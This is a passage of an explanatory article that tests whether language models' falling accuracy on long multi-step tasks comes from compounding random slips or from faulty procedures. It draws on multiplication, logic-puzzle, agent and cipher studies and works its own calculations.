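# Accuracy decay with the number of reasoning steps: testing whether language-model errors are compounding slips

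## The constant-slip model and the curve it predicts

Many of the problems researchers give large language models repeat one operation, such as adding a column of digits, moving a disk from peg to peg, or shifting a letter along the alphabet. Each use of the operation is a step. Models usually get fewer problems right as the number of steps grows, and researchers disagree about what the decline means.

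One explanation for the drop in accuracy is that the model has a correct procedure for the task but makes occasional random mistakes, so a longer problem gives it more chances to go wrong. Another is that its procedure is faulty or incomplete, and longer problems more often need the part that is wrong or missing. If the mistakes are random, running the model several times and taking the majority answer should help, because different runs go wrong in different places. A faulty procedure tends to produce the same wrong answer each time, so taking the majority doesn't correct it. The simplest form of the first explanation also predicts a specific curve of accuracy against problem length, which an experiment can check.

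### Slips and bugs

Educational psychologists studied the same distinction decades ago in children doing subtraction. Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, described a system meant to explain why a pupil makes a mistake, whereas earlier marking only identified the mistake. Two years later, in *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn drew on several thousand students' tests. They count a child's errors as systematic if some procedure produces exactly those wrong answers, and they call a precisely defined faulty variant of the correct procedure a bug. They credit a child with a bug only if it accounts for the answers on an entire test, including the exact digits of the wrong ones. They grant that children also make random errors, which look like "slips", or unintended actions.

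To subtract 187 from 306, a pupil has to borrow in the units column, because 6 is smaller than 7, and the next digit to the left is a zero. The correct procedure borrows from the hundreds, turning the 3 into a 2, the 0 into a 9 and the 6 into 16, which gives 119. A pupil with the bug Borrow-From-Zero changes the 0 to a 9 but leaves the 3 alone. The columns then give 16 − 7 = 9, 9 − 8 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2, so the pupil writes 219. Every single-column subtraction is right. The same pupil would also get 346 − 187 right, because that problem has no zero to borrow from. A teacher who saw only the total score might blame carelessness for the 219.

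Brown and VanLehn trace such bugs to a missing piece of the procedure. The pupil reaches a point where the next action seems impossible, improvises a way round it and carries on. Their catalogue of subtraction bugs is long but incomplete. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, noted that programs of this kind had failed to diagnose about half of the children they analysed, so even in school subtraction many wrong answers are hard to classify.

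A slip is a random error in carrying out a procedure the system has. A bug is a systematic error caused by a wrong or missing part of the procedure, and it recurs whenever the input requires that part. Neither working definition refers to intention, which doesn't help classify a language model's errors.

### From one step to n steps

Suppose a model has the right procedure and only slips. The probability that it gets all n steps right is a product:

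P(all n right) = P(step 1 right) × P(step 2 right, given step 1 right) × … × P(step n right, given all earlier steps right)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds whether or not the steps are independent. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* to show that if each step taken from a correct state succeeds with probability at least q, the chance of a perfect run of n steps is at least q^n.

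Each factor in the product is one minus a step error rate, the probability of a first error at that step given that no error has occurred before it. The constant-slip model gives every step the same rate, 1 − p, where p is the per-step accuracy. Accuracy on n-step problems is then

A(n) = p^n.

The formula depends on four assumptions. The error rate is the same at every step, so the model is as likely to make a mistake at step 80 as at step 2. Errors are independent, so knowing the outcome of one step doesn't help predict the outcome of another. A run that has gone wrong never returns to a correct state, whether by correction or by luck. Finally, every step is needed, so the model can't skip one or reach the answer by another route.

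The independence assumption is easy to misapply. In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) fit p^N to five models on three families of tasks. They describe the formula as a survival function with a constant step error rate and an absorbing failure state, meaning one that a run never leaves. They then argue that accuracy must fall faster than p^N, because an error corrupts the context for all later steps. That doesn't follow, because if failure is absorbing, the run has already failed at its first error. What happens after that can only change the chance of recovery, which the formula already sets to zero.

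Independence does matter when some problems in the set are easier per step than others. A run with no slips in its first twenty steps is probably on an easier problem, so its chance of getting the twenty-first step right is better than average.

Chapra and colleagues found that 14.5% of the correct answers in their benchmark followed a written trace that had already departed from the right sequence, which they attributed to lucky guesses. Whatever the cause, p^n describes the share of flawless runs, which can differ from the share of correct final answers.

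### The straight line and the half-length

Taking logarithms gives ln A(n) = n ln p, so log accuracy plotted against the number of steps is a straight line that starts at zero and has slope ln p. This geometric decay is easier to recognize on a log plot because many different curves look similar on an ordinary plot.

The length at which accuracy reaches one half follows from setting p^n = 0.5:

half-length = ln 0.5 / ln p.

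At p = 0.99, the model's success rate falls to 50% at 69 steps, and at p = 0.999 it does so at 693. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) give the general formula ln s / ln p for the number of steps at which the success rate falls to s. They note that raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% hardly shows on a test of single steps, but makes the problems the model can solve half the time ten times longer. They offer the formula as an illustration under simplifying assumptions, and report that in their own experiments the step error rate rises as a task goes on.

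In the constant-slip model, the chance of a slip at each step doesn't depend on how many steps came before. If each step is correct with probability p = 0.99, a run that has completed 60 steps without a slip has about a 50% chance of completing the next 69 without one, the same as a run that has just begun.

If a language model solves 90% of ten-step problems, its per-step accuracy is the tenth root of 0.90, about 0.9895, or one slip in roughly 95 steps. The constant-slip model then predicts an accuracy of 0.90^5 = 0.59 at fifty steps and 0.90^10 = 0.35 at a hundred, with a half-length of 66 steps (own calculation). The language model would therefore miss about two thirds of the hundred-step problems even if nothing were wrong with its procedure, so low accuracy on long problems must be compared with this prediction before it can count as evidence of a bug.

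### Cliffs, plateaus and jumps

The table sets that prediction beside three invented alternatives. All four follow the same curve up to 30 steps and part afterwards (own calculations).

| Curve | 10 steps | 30 | 31 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric decay | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Cliff: the step error rate rises to 10% after step 30 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.09 | under 0.001 |
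| Plateau: the step error rate falls to zero after step 30 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Jump: problems of more than 30 steps fail half the time for an extra reason | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

A cliff is a pattern in which accuracy holds up on short problems and then falls much faster than geometric decay predicts. On the log plot, the line suddenly steepens. We would expect a cliff if, for example, the model ran out of room to write or lost track of its place in long working.

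On a plateau, accuracy hardly changes over a range of lengths. A high plateau can occur when the model recovers from its errors, and a low one can result from guessing. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is only guessing still scores about 50%, so its curve flattens there instead of falling toward zero.

A jump is a sudden change in accuracy between two neighbouring lengths. In the table, accuracy halves between 30 and 31 steps and then declines at its old rate, so the log plot shows two parallel lines with a gap between them. A bug could cause this if the faulty part of the procedure came into use only at 31 steps. Jumps can also go upward, and an upward jump too large to be sampling noise refutes the constant-slip model, since p cannot exceed one.

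Real curves are noisier than these. Chapra and colleagues ran 40 trials for each model at each length, so many of their measured accuracies are uncertain by 12 to 16 percentage points either way. Noise that large can hide a moderate bend in the curve. The problem is worst at the bottom of a log plot, where the difference between 1 and 2 correct answers out of 40 looks as large as the difference between 20 and 40.

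Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model from Anthropic, seems to depart from the geometric curve on one task, although Chapra and colleagues write that the curve fits in all three task families without exception. The task applies a series of rotations, corner swaps and shifts to a three-by-three grid. They fit p = 0.929 for this model, which predicts 48% accuracy at 10 steps and 2.5% at 50 (own calculation), but the model scored 25% and 10%. Over the four longest lengths, the fit predicts about 8 correct answers in 160 trials, while the reported percentages amount to about 19. Accuracy seems to fall steeply at first and then level off at a low value. Lucky recovery may be part of the reason, since 21% of the model's correct answers on this task came from traces that had gone wrong. A mixture of easy and hard grids would have a similar effect.

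The shape of the curve also depends on the horizontal axis. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a decline that is a straight line when plotted against moves gets steeper with each disk when plotted against disks. No shape is enough by itself to identify its cause, because even a bug can produce a geometric curve if every step has the same small chance of triggering it.

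### Accuracy across lengths and survival within a run

An experimenter can draw such a curve in two ways. One is to set separate batches of problems with 10, 50 and 100 steps and plot the accuracy of each batch. The other is to set only 100-step problems, read the working, and plot the share of runs still free of error after step 10, step 50 and so on. Under the constant-slip model, both methods give the same curve, p^k at k steps. Otherwise the two curves can differ a good deal.

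Suppose that a longer problem makes every step harder, including the first, perhaps because the prompt is longer. If the error rate per step is 1% throughout a 50-step problem and 2% throughout a 100-step problem, accuracy is 0.61 at 50 steps and 0.13 at 100, whereas geometric decay from 0.61 would give 0.37 at 100 (own calculation). Accuracy then seems to collapse as problems get longer, even though the error rate is constant within each run.

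Mixing problems of unequal difficulty creates the opposite illusion, that the model makes fewer errors the longer it works. If half the problems have p = 0.999 and the other half p = 0.98, average accuracy is 0.90 at 10 steps, 0.66 at 50 and 0.52 at 100; a single constant rate that also gives 0.90 at 10 steps would give 0.59 at 50 and 0.35 at 100 (own calculation). The mixed curve is flatter because the model fails most of the hard problems at these longer lengths, so most of its correct answers come from the easy ones.

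This second illusion has already complicated a debate about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used success rates measured by the research organisation METR on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, to propose that an agent has a constant rate of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. This is the constant-slip model with minutes in place of steps. It implies that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. In a footnote he warned that averaging over tasks of unequal difficulty would make the failure rate appear to decline.

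By 2026 Ord had changed his mind and concluded that agents' failure rates do decline as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, responds that success rates across tasks cannot show whether this happens. A mixture of tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, would produce exactly the S-shaped curve that METR fits, provided the curve's slope is shallow enough. A different mixture would produce the same curve even if the failure rate rose throughout each task. Inferring how the failure rate changes during a run from such a curve requires assuming that a task of a given length behaves like the opening stretch of a longer one. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption, and METR's data cannot test it because they contain each task at only one length.

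Experiments that count steps are better suited to testing the constant-slip model, because the experimenter can set the same task at many lengths and can often check each step of the working.

### LeCun's argument and the reply from recovery

The best-known use of the formula is an argument that the current kind of language model has no future. Yann LeCun, of New York University and at the time also of Meta, presented it on a slide in a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024). If each token the model produces has probability e of taking it outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. This probability shrinks exponentially with n, a problem LeCun judged "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He did not state on the Harvard slide that the formula assumes independent errors, but he did in a version for a seminar at New York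 University, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions its premises, especially that no error is ever repaired. An early LessWrong comment on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* made the same objection. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can notice and correct its mistakes, so the probability of error can fall as the text grows.

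Miranda's rival model has two states, on track and off track, with some chance at each step of getting back on track. Suppose the chance of leaving the track is 1% per step and the chance of returning is 5%. Accuracy then starts near one, as before, but levels off at 5/(5 + 1), or 0.83, however long the problem is. Without recovery, the same 1% error rate reduces accuracy to 0.37 after a hundred steps (own calculation). So with a modest ability to correct mistakes, accuracy levels off at a high value instead of decaying exponentially. That ability has to be measured for each model and task, and one corrected mistake shows only that the recovery rate is above zero.

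In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) also object that most tokens are nearly certain once the context is fixed, and that the errors that matter fall on a small fraction of key tokens, perhaps 5% to 10%. If the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, reliability declines more slowly than (1 − e)^n. They describe their paper as a synthesis of other people's results and fit no curves to data. The objection is plausible for an essay, where a few decisions may govern many pages. It is much weaker for column addition or a sequence of disk moves, where each step adds at least one new token that has to be right. The number of key tokens then grows in proportion to the number of steps, so accuracy again follows a geometric curve, with n counting steps instead of tokens.

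## Multiplication, logic puzzles and dynamic programming in GPT-3 and GPT-4

In early 2023, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed two reasons for such failures. First, the model lacks a general procedure for the task and instead matches parts of a problem to computations it met in training. Second, slips compound, because an early error spreads to everything that depends on it. They argued for both explanations, but the two lead to different predictions about where accuracy should fall.

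The tasks were long multiplication of numbers with up to five digits, a logic puzzle and a small optimization problem. In the logic puzzle, known as Einstein's puzzle, a set of clues determines who lives in which house and what each person owns. The optimization problem is to choose numbers from a list of whole numbers between −5 and 5 so that their sum is as large as possible and no two are next to each other in the list. For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the best selection is 3 and 5, with a sum of 8. Dynamic programming solves this by working backwards from the end of the list. The best total from any position onward is the largest of zero, the best total from the next position onward, and the current number plus the best total from two positions on.

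### Computation graphs

To compare problems of different sizes, Dziri and colleagues drew each solution as a computation graph. Each value in the working is a node, with arrows from the values used to compute it. Their graph for 7 × 49 starts with the digits 7, 4 and 9. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, which splits into a 6 and a 3, and the 3 is the last digit of the answer. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, which splits into a 2 and an 8. The 28 stands for 28 tens, so its 8 belongs in the same column as the 6. Adding the 8 and the 6 gives 14, so the middle digit is 4 and the 1 carries over. Adding the carried 1 to the 2 gives the first digit, 3, so the answer is 343.

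A node's layer is the length of the longest path to it from an input digit, and the graph's depth is its highest layer. In the graph for 7 × 49, the 63 and the 28 are in layer 1, the 14 is in layer 3 and the answer is in layer 6. Dziri and colleagues measure how wide a computation is by its average parallelism, which is the number of nodes divided by the depth. For 7 × 49 this is 14/6, or about 2.3 (own calculation). GPT-4's accuracy in multiplication fell as average parallelism rose.

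### GPT-4 without worked examples

Dziri and colleagues first tested the models zero-shot, meaning with no worked examples in the prompt. On 3-by-3-digit problems, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) scored 55% and GPT-4 scored 59%. *Solving the multiplication problem of a large language model system* (2023) lists their GPT-4 results on larger problems as 4% at 4-by-4 and 0% at 5-by-5.

Multiplying two k-digit numbers by the school method takes k² single-digit products, which is 9 for 3-by-3, 16 for 4-by-4 and 25 for 5-by-5. If each product is a step, GPT-4's 59% accuracy at 3-by-3 implies a per-step accuracy of p = 0.943. The constant-slip model then predicts 39% at 4-by-4 and 23% at 5-by-5 (own calculation), far above what GPT-4 achieved.

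The school method also involves carrying and adding up columns, so digit products may be the wrong thing to count. Including those additions gives about 23 operations for a 3-by-3 problem and 43 for a 4-by-4 problem, which lowers the predicted 4-by-4 accuracy only to 37%. For the compounding-slip model to predict 4%, a 4-by-4 problem would need six times as many steps as a 3-by-3 problem. The number of steps would have to grow with roughly the sixth power of the number of digits, but in long multiplication it grows with the square (own calculations).

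Two later experiments found nearly the same numbers for GPT-4. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, ran 100 trials at each size and measured 97% accuracy at 2-by-2, 60% at 3-by-3, 6% at 4-by-4 and 0% at 5-by-5. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, ran 500 trials at each size and included factors of different lengths, which gives results between the square sizes. For those problems, the table averages the results for the two orders of the factors. It also compares the results with a constant-slip curve that passes through the 3-by-3 result (own calculation).

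| Digit products | Sizes | GPT-4 in Ball and colleagues | Constant-slip curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2×2 | 100% | 77% |
| 6 | 2×3, 3×2 | 91.1% | 67% |
| 8 | 2×4, 4×2 | 74.5% | 59% |
| 9 | 3×3 | 55.2% | 55% |
| 10 | 2×5, 5×2 | 44.5% | 52% |
| 12 | 3×4, 4×3 | 17.2% | 45% |
| 15 | 3×5, 5×3 | 7.2% | 37% |
| 16 | 4×4 | 3.2% | 35% |
| 20 | 4×5, 5×4 | 1.5% | 27% |
| 25 | 5×5 | 0% | 19% |

Accuracy falls with every increase in the number of digit products, so the count partly reflects difficulty. But the decline is much steeper at higher counts. Each additional product cuts accuracy by about 4.6% between 4 and 6 products, and by about a third between 9 and 16 (own calculations). For 5-by-5-digit multiplication, the constant-slip curve predicts about 96 correct answers in 500, but GPT-4 gave none.

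The prediction still fails when it starts from a different 3-by-3 figure. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports that GPT-4 solved 46% of three-digit problems written in ordinary digits, but only 17% when the numbers were spelled out in alternating capitals. Even the 46% implies 25% at 4-by-4 (own calculation). The drop with spelling also shows that some errors come from reading the numbers, which a count of multiplication steps leaves out. The order of the factors matters too. In the tests by Ball and colleagues, accuracy on problems with a four-digit and a two-digit factor was 80% in one order and 69% in the other, although both orders require eight single-digit multiplications.

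Unequal difficulty among problems of the same size can't explain the sharp drop in accuracy either, because such a mixture makes the curve flatter. The constant-slip model could still fail even if the language model follows the right procedure. Larger problems have longer intermediate results, and each step may be harder when there are more of them to keep track of. Qiu and colleagues and Ball and colleagues also asked GPT-4 only for the answer, not its working, so we don't know whether it carried out anything like sixteen successive digit products.

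The wrong answers offer a clue. Ball and colleagues give the example of 6438 × 9038, which is 58186644. GPT-4 answered 58169844, with the first three digits and the last two correct. Dziri and colleagues found this pattern in general, and they had predicted it with a measure called relative information gain. If H(Y) is the uncertainty about an output digit Y and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once some input digits X are known, the gain is

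(H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y).

The gain is 1 if X fully determines Y and 0 if X doesn't help predict Y. The last digits of the two factors determine the last digit of the product, so the gain is 1. The first digits of the factors predict the first digit of the product with a gain of about 0.79. For the second-last digit of the product, the best pair of input digits gives a gain of only about 0.10. A model can therefore get the ends of a product right from a few input digits, but the middle requires most of the multiplication. GPT-4's errors are in the middle digits, as expected of a model that had learned only the easy relations. Slips would also be most common there, since the middle columns contain the most digit products and receive carries from the right.

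Accuracy on the logic puzzle declines similarly, though there are fewer data points. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* gives GPT-4's accuracy as 100% with two houses and two attributes, 10% with four of each and 0% with five. If filling each cell of the solution table is a step with the same error rate, 10% accuracy over 16 cells implies 56% over 4 cells (own calculation), compared with the 100% GPT-4 achieved. Counting cells is a rough measure of steps, because Dziri and colleagues define a step as one round of elimination, which can fill several cells and may combine several clues. Larger puzzles may need harder rounds as well as more rounds.

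### The edge of the training range

Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 (text-davinci-003), an older OpenAI model, by continuing its training on about 1.8 million multiplication problems with their answers. The factors had up to four digits, and each problem required at most nine single-digit multiplications, so the largest problems were 3-by-3 and 4-by-2 digits. The researchers set aside 10% of the problems for validation and 10% for testing.

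GPT-3 was almost perfect on test problems of these sizes. On slightly larger 4-by-3 problems, it was right 2% of the time, according to Quanta Magazine.

Compounding slips can't produce a drop like this. A 4-by-3 problem has 12 digit products, compared with 9 in a 3-by-3 problem. If GPT-3 got 99% of 3-by-3 problems right, a constant slip rate would give 98.7% on 4-by-3 problems. For accuracy to fall to 2%, the larger problem would need about 390 times as many steps as the smaller one (own calculations). Accuracy dropped abruptly exactly where the training data ended, and what GPT-3 had learned to do with three-digit factors didn't carry over when one factor had a fourth digit.

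The near-perfect scores inside the range are also weaker evidence of a general procedure than they seem. The training set treated 123 × 456 and 456 × 123 as different problems. If the researchers split the problems at random, about 80% of the 3-by-3 test problems also appeared in the training data in reverse order (own calculation). A model that had learned only that order doesn't matter could have answered many of them from memory.

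The other two tasks gave the same result. For dynamic programming, Dziri and colleagues trained on lists of up to five numbers and tested on lists of six to ten. A sixth number adds one step to the backward pass and one to the selection, by the count in their appendix, yet accuracy fell sharply on the longer lists.

They also trained GPT-3 to write out its working in a scratchpad. This training covered multiplication up to 3-by-2 digits and used about 250 tokens per problem, compared with 20 for the question and answer alone. The model again did almost perfectly on the sizes it was trained on and failed on larger ones. This failure is more surprising than the one without a scratchpad, because the model could now use the digit products and carries it had already written out.

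The format of the scratchpad may be partly responsible. The scratchpad multiplies digit by digit but adds the partial products in a single final line. A 3-by-2 problem has two partial products, labeled A and B. With a three-digit second factor, the model has to create a third and add all three in one line, which none of its training examples included. That line also involves more additions as the numbers get longer, so the difficulty of a written step isn't constant. Dziri and colleagues didn't report how often the first error was in the final line.

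Training GPT-3 for longer didn't help. The researchers continued for 60 passes through the data without scratchpads, at a cost of $50,000, and for 40 passes with them. They hoped for grokking, where a model starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training examples. This didn't happen, though even longer training might have produced it. They also trained GPT2-XL, a smaller and older model, from scratch on 90 million problems up to 4-by-4, with every digit as a separate token. It failed even on 3-by-3 problems, so the way GPT-3 splits numbers into tokens probably doesn't fully explain its errors.

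Later work has raised the problem size at which models fail, sometimes by a lot. According to Quanta Magazine, Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland and his colleagues trained a model to add 20-digit numbers, marking each digit with its position. The model then added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, compared with about 3% for a model without the marks. An accuracy of 98% over 100 columns corresponds to a per-step accuracy of 0.9998 (own calculation). The model without the marks may have been losing track of which digits belonged together, a fault in the procedure that would look like a collapse in arithmetic ability.

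*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) reports that transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, failed to add numbers longer than those in training when they were trained only on addition with the digits written in reverse. When they were also trained on related tasks with longer numbers, they could add longer numbers too, often up to the length used in the related task. The number of addition steps was the same in both conditions, so the difference in accuracy came from what the models had learned.

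Other kinds of network have stayed accurate further beyond their training range. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports training Mamba, a network that processes text through a running internal state, to multiply using written working and tools. Mamba trained on first factors of up to 20 digits and stayed accurate up to 1,000 digits, while transformers trained on the same material generally did worse. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) describes a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update by one local rule, with only 321 learned parameters. It trained on numbers of 2 to 6 bits and made no errors at any tested length up to 4,096 bits. This shows that a system can learn multiplication from short examples without failing at the edge of its training range, although the automaton isn't a language model and its design suits the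 task unusually well.

Newer large language models have improved at multiplication. In an interview published by AIhub, a researcher said that GPT-4o had struggled with four-digit multiplication, while OpenAI's o1, a thinking model, struggled beyond nine digits. Researchers later fitted decay curves to the accuracy of thinking models on both multiplication and dynamic programming, and the section on eight tasks discusses those fits.

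### Where the errors occur in the graph

When a model writes out its working, an experimenter can compare its graph with the correct one, node by node. Dziri and colleagues put the nodes into four categories:

- A fully correct node has the right value, and so do all the nodes it depends on, with every computation along the way correct.
- A local error is a wrong computation from correct inputs, such as writing 7 × 9 = 62.
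- A propagation error is a correct computation from at least one wrong input, such as adding 8 to that 62 and getting 70.
- A restoration error is a wrong computation that nevertheless arrives at the right value.

Dziri and colleagues applied the categories to GPT-4, prompted with a few worked scratchpads, and to their GPT-3 fine-tuned on scratchpads. Almost all nodes in the first layers were fully correct. The share fell toward zero in deeper layers, and propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. They concluded that the models can perform single steps but "fail to plan and compose several of these steps" into a correct solution.

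A model with a perfect plan and occasional slips would produce the same pattern, so that conclusion doesn't follow from it. Take a chain of 20 steps, each correct with probability 0.95 and with no recovery. At the last step, 36% of runs are fully correct and 2% make their first error there. In about 59%, the last computation is correct but uses a wrong input, which is a propagation error (own calculation). Propagation errors outnumber the others because one slip gives every later step a wrong input.

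A better comparison would use only the nodes whose inputs are right. Dividing local errors by the sum of local errors and fully correct nodes estimates the step error rate in each layer. Under the constant-slip model, this ratio is the same at every depth (5% in the example). A ratio that rose with depth, or was high for one operation and near zero for the others, would suggest something other than constant slips. This ratio can be calculated from the four categories, but Dziri and colleagues interpreted the raw shares instead.

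Restoration errors, in which the model reaches a correct value by an incorrect computation, were common in dynamic programming and in the puzzle. Dziri and colleagues took them as signs of memorization. Chance is a simpler possible explanation in dynamic programming, where the answer is a list that marks each number as chosen or not, so a wrong computation can easily produce the right mark.

In multiplication, restoration errors were close to zero, but the final answers gave a similar hint. Of the correct answers to 4-by-2 problems, a size not included in the scratchpad training, 82.3% came with at least one error in the graph. The corresponding figure in Chapra and colleagues' benchmark was 14.5%. Correct 4-by-2 answers were therefore more than five times as common as flawless runs (own calculation), so a curve of final-answer accuracy would badly overstate how reliably the model carried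 out the written procedure. Dziri and colleagues suggest that the model may have seen many of these products in its original training. If so, it could reach an answer by recall as well as by calculation, and the assumption that every step is needed fails.

### The two propositions and the recovery floor

Dziri and colleagues supported the compounding explanation with two mathematical results. Proposition 4.1 concerns steps that don't depend on one another. Multiplying an m-digit number by an n-digit number, for example, requires n separate multiplications by a single digit, followed by an addition. Suppose that each part is wrong with probability e, that the errors are independent and that the final addition is always done correctly. All n parts are then right with probability (1 − e)^n. If at least one part is wrong, the errors can still cancel and leave the right answer, with a probability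 of at most c. Adding the two cases gives

P(correct) ≤ (1 − e)^n + c(1 − (1 − e)^n),

and therefore

P(wrong) ≥ (1 − c)(1 − (1 − e)^n).

As n grows, the bound on the probability of error rises to 1 − c. For multiplication, the chance that errors cancel shrinks to zero as n grows, so the probability of error approaches one.

Proposition 4.2 concerns steps that each work on the result of the one before, as in the backward pass of the dynamic program. Let s_n be the probability that the result is correct after n steps. A correct result stays correct with probability 1 − e. An incorrect one becomes correct again with probability c, which now stands for recovery. Hence

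s_n = (1 − e)s_(n−1) + c(1 − s_(n−1)) = (1 − e − c)s_(n−1) + c.

To find where this settles, set s_n and s_(n−1) both equal to s. The equation becomes s(e + c) = c, so s = c/(c + e). Subtracting this value from both sides of the previous equation shows that the distance from it shrinks by the factor 1 − e − c at every step. With s_1 = 1 − e, the result is

s_n = c/(c + e) + (1 − e − c)^(n−1) × (1 − e − c/(c + e)).

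With e = 0.05 and c = 0.01, accuracy falls to 0.62 after 10 steps, 0.20 after 50 and 0.168 after 100, and levels off at about 0.167. Without recovery, it would be 0.60, 0.08 and 0.006 (own calculation). The system in this example has the right procedure and slips at a constant rate, but its plateau is low because an error is five times as likely as a recovery. A low plateau is therefore no evidence of a wrong procedure. Miranda's two-state model follows the same formula, but its plateau is high because recovery is more likely than error.

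The floor assumes that the recovery probability is exactly c. Dziri and colleagues assume only that it is at most c, which makes c/(c + e) an upper limit on long-run accuracy. Their main text mistakenly says that the probability of error in both propositions decreases exponentially with n. Under their formulas, it increases, and its distance from the limit decreases exponentially. The main text's formula for Proposition 4.2 also omits the final −c/(c + e) that appears in the appendix derivation.

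The propositions are correct under their assumptions, but as Dziri and colleagues note, they apply to any system that estimates a step with some error, which would include a person calculating by hand. How soon accuracy collapses depends on e, and the proofs would still hold if e were one in a million. The argument that c must be much smaller than e covers only recoveries in which a second error happens to undo the first. A model can also recover by rereading the question or checking its work, and the many flawed graphs with correct answers suggest that GPT-3 sometimes reached the answer another way.

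The propositions also cannot account for the two clearest results in the study. With fixed e and c, accuracy never falls faster than geometrically, but GPT-4's accuracy fell much faster than that between 9- and 16-digit products. A fixed error rate also does not explain why GPT-3's performance changed at the exact problem size where its training data stopped.

### Matching pieces of computations

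The matching explanation does predict a drop at the edge of the training range. To test it more directly, Dziri and colleagues counted how often each node in a model's graph, together with everything it depends on, occurred in the training data. These pieces of computation appeared there considerably more often for problems the model got right than for those it got wrong, in both multiplication and dynamic programming. They inferred that the model solves a new problem by joining pieces it has already seen.

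The correlation could also arise because pieces that occur often are easier. Qiu and colleagues trained small transformers to multiply a five-digit number by a single digit and found that error was low when that digit was 0 or 1 and high when carries ran through several columns in a row, as in 47134 × 9. A model that followed the school method but slipped more often on long carries would therefore do better on the easy problems, whether or not it had seen their pieces before. Separating the two explanations would require problems of equal difficulty whose pieces differ in frequency. Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that they could establish only a correlation because they had no access to the models' internal activity.

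Qiu and colleagues had that access for their small transformers, and they found a bug. When the model wrote its answer from left to right, its attention covered only three neighbouring digits at a time, but a carry that runs through several columns depends on at least four. Any problem with such a carry triggered the bug. Longer numbers have more places where one can occur, so a bug like this makes accuracy fall with length even if the model never slips. Writing the answer from right to left made each carry available for the next column, and raised the accuracy of a model with three attention heads from 89.8% to 99.3%.

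*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) trained transformers on 4-by-4-digit multiplication, the size at which GPT-4's accuracy had collapsed. University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* reports that models with two to twelve layers all stayed below 1% accuracy under standard training. Each digit of the product depends on the digit products in its own column and in all the columns to its right, which a running sum can summarize. When the researchers added a training signal that rewarded the model for predicting this sum, a two-layer model reached 99%. The task had as many steps as before, so the number of chances to slip can't explain the earlier failures. The models had lacked the running sum, which the procedure needs. GPT-4 is far larger and had much more varied training, so it may fail at 4-by-4 for other reasons, but a missing running sum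 would explain why the middle digits of its answers go wrong.

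## Shift ciphers, where the shift sets the number of steps

In multiplication, a problem with more steps is also longer and probably rarer in the training data, so a fall in accuracy has several possible causes. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, used shift ciphers, which let an experimenter vary these causes separately. They moved every letter of a word the same number of places forward in the alphabet and asked a language model to recover the original word.

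With a shift of 3, "stay" becomes "vwdb". To decode it, we move v back to s, w to t, d to a, and b past the start of the alphabet to y. With a shift of 23, "stay" becomes "pqxv". Moving each letter back 23 places recovers the word, but so does moving each letter forward 3 places, because the alphabet has 26 letters. The shorter route for a shift of k therefore takes min(k, 26 − k) steps per letter.

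Here, one step moves one letter by one place in the alphabet. Decoding a seven-letter word with a shift of k takes 7k steps if the solver only counts backwards, and 7 × min(k, 26 − k) steps if it takes the shorter route. Under the constant-slip model, the first solver's accuracy falls steadily up to a shift of 25, while the second's is lowest at 13 and is the same at 25 as at 1.

### Separating steps, familiarity and probability

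A shift of 12 involves no more reading or writing than a shift of 2, since the word stays the same length. (A later section covers the opposite design, which replaces letters by their neighbours along longer and longer strings.)

A shift's familiarity doesn't steadily rise or fall with the number of steps either. *Embers of Autoregression* searched C4, a large collection of web text, for phrases such as "rot-13" and "Caesar cipher", and checked the results by hand. The most common shifts were 13 (which online forums use to hide spoilers), 3 (which Julius Caesar used) and 1 (the simplest example). A shift of 13 was about 60 times as common as a shift of 2. The paper counted mentions, which may not include a worked example, and assumed that C4 resembles GPT-4's training data.

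The experimenter can also choose how probable the answer is, because any string of letters can be encoded. Prabhakar and colleagues ranked seven-letter strings by the probability that GPT-2, an older language model, assigns them. They formed five groups, from likely words such as "mariner" and "shrines" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". With 100 strings per group and 25 shifts, each prompt had 12,500 problems (own calculation). They tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B, both from 2024.

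### Accuracy with and without written working

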